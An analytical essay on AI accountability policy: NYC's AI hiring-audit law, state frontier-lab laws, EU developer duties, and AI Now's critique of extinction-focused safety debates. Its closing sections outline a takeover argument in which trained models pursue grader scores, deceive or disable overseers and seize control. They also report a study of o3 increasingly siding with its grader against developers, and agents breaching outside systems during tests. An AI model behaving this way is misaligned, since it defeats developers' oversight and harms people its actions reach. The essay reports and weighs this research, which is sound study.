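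In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

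The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human judgment, and the employer decides whether that is so. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Their sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates.

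The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

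The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, later reviewed how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. All 32 companies had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt noted in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so the agency was checking employers that had at least tried to comply.

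The results support much of what Kak and Myers West predicted. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing, which is a lot to ask of someone applying for dozens of jobs. But most of the failures came from how the city wrote and enforced this law. It could have set a minimum ratio, required employers to file every audit in a public register and put duties on the vendors that build the tools. A ban that relied on the same telephone line for complaints would have failed too.

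Enforcement may now improve, though as at the FTC, much will depend on who runs the agency. The city agreed to carry out ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. Under Mayor Mamdani the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Khan. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

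### Audits of frontier labs

Several states have since passed laws for the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks (documents describing which dangers they test for and how they respond) and report incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

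Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 315 avoids one weakness of the New York City law, because there are only a few large frontier developers, all well known, and a missing audit would be conspicuous. The complaint about vague standards is more serious here than in hiring, where auditors have an agreed ratio to calculate. There is no equivalent number for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The auditors will also need access to unreleased models and internal tests, which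 the developers control. Still, companies will find it harder to hide failures when outsiders audit them every year than when they report on themselves.

### One hiring tool under three rules

Suppose a software company licenses a general-purpose model, builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to a hospital. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. The tool passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women to the next round, an impact ratio of 0.7. The outcome depends on the kind of law that applies. This example assumes that a law requiring proof of fitness would set the minimum ratio at 0.8.

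| Rule | If the ratio is 0.7 | If nobody has tested the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Audit law like New York City's | The hospital publishes the ratio and may keep using the tool | The tool stays in use unless the city investigates |
| Proof of fitness before release | The software company cannot sell the tool until it fixes the problem | The software company cannot sell the tool |
| Ban on automated hiring | The tool is illegal | The tool is illegal |

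The audit law has the least effect. The hospital could even avoid the audit by giving the tool's score the same weight as an interview. Other laws might still help the women. Illinois's Human Rights Act, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But someone would first have to notice the pattern, and individual applicants see only their own rejections.

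A duty to prove fitness would require the software company to test the tool before it was used on any applicant. To fix the problem, the company might need to know what data the original developer had used, which is one reason Kak and Myers West want developers to document their models. The test results might not hold at the hospital, whose applicants could differ from those in the test. If the developer updated its model the following month, the software company would have to test the tool again.

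The ban is the simplest rule in theory, and Kak and Myers West listed automated hiring and firing among the uses they considered inappropriate in any context. But a regulator would have to decide whether a ranking counts as automated hiring if a recruiter reads it before deciding, and much the same question undermined the New York City law. A ban would also remove a tool with a ratio of 0.95, even if the recruiters who replaced it were more biased. Their bias would go unnoticed because hospitals do not have to audit their recruiters.

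The alternatives to audits need measurement too, as people who defend audits can point out. An inspector enforcing a ban on emotion recognition has to examine software to find out what it infers, and a company proving its product fit for release submits something very like an audit. Audits still should not be the main remedy, because the city's law leaves a tool in use when the evidence is missing or bad, while a duty to prove fitness keeps it off the market. That duty also gives Kak and Myers West a reason to want better audits, since a regulator cannot refuse a product without a reliable way to test it.

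### What a company would have to prove

AI Now took up the comparison with medicine in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by Anna Lenhart and Myers West. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the American market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. A poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress also required proof that drugs work. The most useful feature of this system for AI policy is that it makes companies produce evidence. A company that needs approval will pay for trials that no university or charity could afford.

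Companies test a drug for a particular disease, at a particular dose and in a particular group of patients. The hiring tool fits this pattern fairly well, since its maker could show that high-ranked applicants do better at the job and that the tool does not unfairly exclude one group. A general-purpose model has no single use, so nobody can say what it would mean for it to "work". Its developer could more plausibly prove narrower claims, such as that the model does not give useful help with biological weapons, and leave the makers of hiring or medical products built on it to prove the rest. Even that is difficult, because it is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

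Drug trials take years, while AI companies replace their models within months. An approval that took two years would cover a model that few people still wanted. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis. A regulator could shorten the delay by approving a developer's testing methods in advance and reviewing only major changes in full, but a small update can also introduce a new fault.

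Strict rules could strengthen the companies Kak and Myers West want to weaken, because a company like Google can spread the cost of an approval over billions of users, unlike a startup. This is the most awkward objection for them because it uses their own argument about concentration. One answer is to tie the duties to risk or size, as New York's RAISE Act does with its $500 million threshold. That would spare small developers, but they can also release dangerous products. For a hiring tool, the regulator could instead pay for a test that every vendor uses, which would cut the cost without lowering the standard.

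### Developers' duties in the European Union

When Kak and Myers West published their report, the EU was still deciding whether its AI Act should cover the original developers of general-purpose models. The researcher Alex Engler argued that it makes more sense to regulate the companies that apply a model, because even a well-designed model can be used unsafely. A leaked US government paper reportedly called duties on developers burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. Kak and Myers West wanted both groups to have duties. The hospital's software supplier should check how its tool treats applicants. But it cannot correct the developer's choices about training data it never saw, and the developer earns money from every licence.

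The EU largely sided with them. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from part of the documentation.

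The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much greater threat to a frontier lab than New York's $1 million. Unlike drug regulation, the rules let a developer release a model without the regulator's prior approval. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

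## Their criticism of safety debates led by frontier labs

Kak and Myers West think the debate about AI safety focuses on the wrong dangers and gives AI companies too much influence. They mainly criticize talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Brauner and Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023). Other scholars and AI executives also signed it.

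### What they wrote in 2023

Kak and Myers West had objected to such warnings a month earlier. In the AI Now Institute's 2023 report, they wrote that large language models had attracted the most "hype, and fear-mongering" of the past year. A footnote cited *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They thought that excitement and anxiety both made the models, which often failed to answer sensibly, look like a historic turning point and drew attention away from discrimination, security flaws and environmental damage. In the introduction, they proposed to treat AI "not as a philosophical futurist exercise" but as something already in use on people.

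Myers West told The Verge that leaders like Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, "position accountability right out into the future". She wanted to discuss faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation instead. The AI Now Institute reposted her remark in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*.

In November 2023, the month of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the two published *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* in The Atlantic. They argued that discussions of AI are often far removed from how people use it, and that AI already poses economic and physical threats, mainly to the most vulnerable.

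Kak and West's position was closer to the pause letter's than their tone suggests. In their 2023 report, they praised *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, for asking whether society should build such models at all.

Their criticism, with later work by AI Now, contains four claims that people often run together:

1. Attention to existential risk crowds out the harms that AI does now.
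2. Company leaders decide who counts as an expert on AI's dangers.
3. Rules built around frontier models, and voluntary promises, favour the companies they are meant to restrain.
4. Labs have replaced established safety engineering with weaker standards of their own.

A lab could have poor safety standards even if talk of extinction distracted nobody, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

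*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the three studies, participants rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter.

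The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of present harms was less consistent:

| Belief about present harms | Earlier study | June 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | +0.18 out of 5 (February) | +0.12 out of 5, not significant |
| They are likely | +0.36 out of 10 (May), not significant | +0.07 out of 10, not significant |
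| Their impact would be large | −0.42 out of 10 (May), borderline | +0.11 out of 10, not significant |

These verdicts account for the large number of hypotheses tested. Only the 0.42-point drop fits the fear of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants in June also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

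The experiments measured people's opinions after they read a few headlines, so they could not show what legislators or donors do. Even when people rate two dangers as serious, a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

Evidence from late 2023 is mixed on whether warnings of extinction drew policymakers and donors away from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses, after months of headlines about extinction. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's current harms. But at the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

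Policymakers then turned away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. If talk of existential risk had been the main obstacle to action on discrimination, a decline in such talk should have helped. Instead, the FTC turned against safeguards on AI bias in July 2026, two months before the risk of extinction was back in the headlines. A change of president explains the FTC's shift much better than distraction by existential risk does.

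Kak and Myers West have a better case about news coverage. A debate over slowing frontier AI dominated American technology policy in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Yet data centres were still an issue in the midterm elections that November. The evidence supports a weak version of the claim, that talk of extinction can dominate the news for a month, but nobody has shown that it deprives other causes of laws or funding.

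### Who counts as an expert

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risks of their technology and decide whether to accept them, helped by lobbying power that government science advisers never had. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that a technologist in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts also made the decision.

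Companies influence who can study their models from the inside. The 2023 report recounted how Google forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Gebru studied present harms and the OpenAI employees worked on safety, so critics from both camps can lose their jobs.

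The companies have much less control over whom the public hears. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 went viral. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly", as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

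Anyone who thinks that all talk of extinction serves the labs has to explain why Bengio wants their safety staff to leave. If the most worried employees take his advice, the public will gain independent critics, but fewer people inside the labs will be willing to raise an alarm about a model that outsiders have never seen.

### Promises, and rules built around the labs

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Trump had called safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Lau and colleagues noted that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies decide the extent of their own oversight. This is good evidence for the part of the claim about voluntary promises, because a company that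 has signed the accord can say it has accepted oversight while keeping the right to define it.

The part about binding rules is harder to judge. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. Gebru called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture" in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that the chief executives were asking for regulation in September 2026.

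But the industry has also lobbied against rules for developers. In September 2022, ten industry associations led by the Software Alliance opposed any legal liability for developers of general-purpose models in Europe. Companies hoping to use heavy regulation to keep out competitors would hardly have done that. A simpler explanation is that they support rules they can accept and oppose the rest, as most industries do.

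Kak and Myers West asked for duties on the original developers, so they cannot object to every rule built around frontier models. Their objection has to be about who writes the rules and whether anyone enforces them. AI Now's senior director, Kate Brennan, made this kind of objection in November 2026, when she said an essay by an OpenAI executive came from a company "trying to advocate for policies for its own benefit".

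Coxon and Bengio show that many people who fear extinction oppose the labs, but this does not rule out regulatory capture. A company can use a sincere scientist's warning to argue for a law that benefits the company. Looking at whom a law burdens is more useful. New York's RAISE Act spares smaller developers, so it does little to protect the largest companies from new competitors. A licensing system with high fixed costs would deserve more suspicion, whoever proposed it.

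### How safe is safe enough?

The paper by Khlaaf and Myers West is mainly about the fourth claim, on engineering standards. It depends on two terms. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society is willing to bear. A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a level above which someone has to act and below which people may accept the risk.

Starr proposed limiting anyone's risk of death from nuclear power to about one in 10,000 per year, which he compared with the accepted risks of everyday life. Under his proposal, designers would aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. To set such a limit, a society must decide how to compare different kinds of harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but Starr pointed out that a society that values individuals considers the first outcome worse. He thought military organisations and autocracies give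 too little weight to individuals.

Engineers then work out how reliable the safeguards must be. Suppose that pressure in a chemical tank would reach a deadly level once in ten years if nothing stopped it, and that the regulator tolerates one such accident in 50,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That corresponds to Safety Integrity Level 3 on a four-level scale, where level 1 allows up to one failure in ten and level 4 at most one in 10,000.

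Finally, the company has to justify its claim that the plant meets the threshold. It writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators often base their approval on it.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI labs of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing what they require. Their example is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which uses a safety case to help set a target. In traditional engineering, the target comes first, and the safety case must show that the system meets it. Labs also promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" or "autonomously" undermine safety measures, without defining those words or stating an acceptable probability. Labs test what a model can do in general, whereas a safety engineer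 asks what could go wrong in one specific use, even when the system does what its designers intended.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned about this in military uses, such as choosing targets. They argue that rushing to adopt commercial models to keep the United States ahead of China, as advocates urge, may instead give China an advantage, because armed forces that use these models also take on their security flaws, including ways to tamper with their data. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that such models were "not recommended for operational use cases". A Pentagon task force nevertheless chose to evaluate the models' general capabilities, and its work ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

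The argument is convincing for targeting software, which has a defined job and countable errors, but less so for a general-purpose model. Nobody can say how often such a model will be in a situation where it might deceive its developer, so there is no known rate comparable to that of the tank that overheats once in ten years. A lab that wrote a separate safety case for each use of its model would still have to deal with uses it had not foreseen.

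Khlaaf and Myers West also lump together people who want opposite things. They describe "AI safety" proponents as working to speed up AI's adoption in defence and critical infrastructure, which may be true of companies selling to the Pentagon but is not true of Bengio.

The pessimists could even use Starr's threshold to support their case. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is roughly 1 percent a year for every person alive, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. Khlaaf could fairly reply that the figure is one man's judgment, not the result of a hazard analysis. But by her own standard the burden of proof is on the lab, and a lab that cannot produce a better estimate has not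 shown that it meets the threshold.

### Are the future risks hypothetical?

Critics of extinction warnings have called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk", in the words of a Washington Post article quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). One answer, summarized in that paper's title, is that even a small chance of enormous damage deserves attention. This rule is sound, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which of many imaginable disasters to prepare for. Safety researchers therefore need to identify a plausible cause and provide some evidence for it.

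Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, offered a cause in November 2026. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The argument behind the warning runs like this:

1. Developers train models by rewarding high scores from a grader, which may be a program or another model.
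2. A high score and a helpful answer are not always the same thing.
3. Training therefore teaches models to pursue the score, even against the wishes of their users and developers.
4. A more capable model has more ways to raise its score, including deceiving or disabling whoever checks it.
5. A capable enough model could therefore take control away from people.

Højmark and colleagues tested the third step in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

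The experiment involved one older model with beliefs the researchers had planted, and siding with a grader is very different from seizing power. It supports the third step of the argument, but the last two remain predictions. Still, calling the whole argument speculation is no longer accurate. The result also creates a problem for the kind of safety engineering Khlaaf prefers. Unlike a valve, a model that has learned to please graders could do well in a test and behave differently in use, so its failure rate in testing would be a poor guide to its failure rate elsewhere.

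In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new incidents in which AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Scholars at a Harvard forum in November debated how government should respond to one attack, on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, blamed the companies for not following standard cybersecurity practice. A safety researcher might put more weight on training that leaves agents prone to breaking into systems. The two explanations are compatible, since better security could contain such an agent.

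### AI Now in late 2026

AI Now's staff have said more about safety without endorsing predictions of extinction. Myers West and Jennifer Huddleston discussed how to regulate AI on C-SPAN on 8 October. In Wired on 10 November, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from what the AI Now Institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and pointed to the established field of risk assessment.

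Brennan joined a New York Times discussion on 26 October about what the rules should be. The institute says she moved the discussion from "abstract risk" to the harm done by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Seven weeks earlier, Coxon, who fears extinction, had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

The two camps could support several of the same rules. Kak and Myers West want companies to prove that a product is fit for release, and someone who shares Christiano's fears has even more reason to want that. Neither camp has much reason to trust a company's report on itself. Florida is trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would suit both Bengio's allies and critics of self-regulation. Protection for employees who report dangers would have helped both Gebru and the researchers OpenAI fired.

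If a model passed every test for discrimination, security and reliability, AI Now would still ask who owned it and how it affected workers. By contrast, someone who expects an AI takeover might want to stop the developer from training a stronger model, even if the developer were a small public laboratory with no connection to Big Tech.

Kak's strategy also differs. She wants AI to be an issue that affects "people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing over there". The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that her case is the easier one to make, because people already find present harms more likely, and that she could acknowledge the larger danger without losing her audience.
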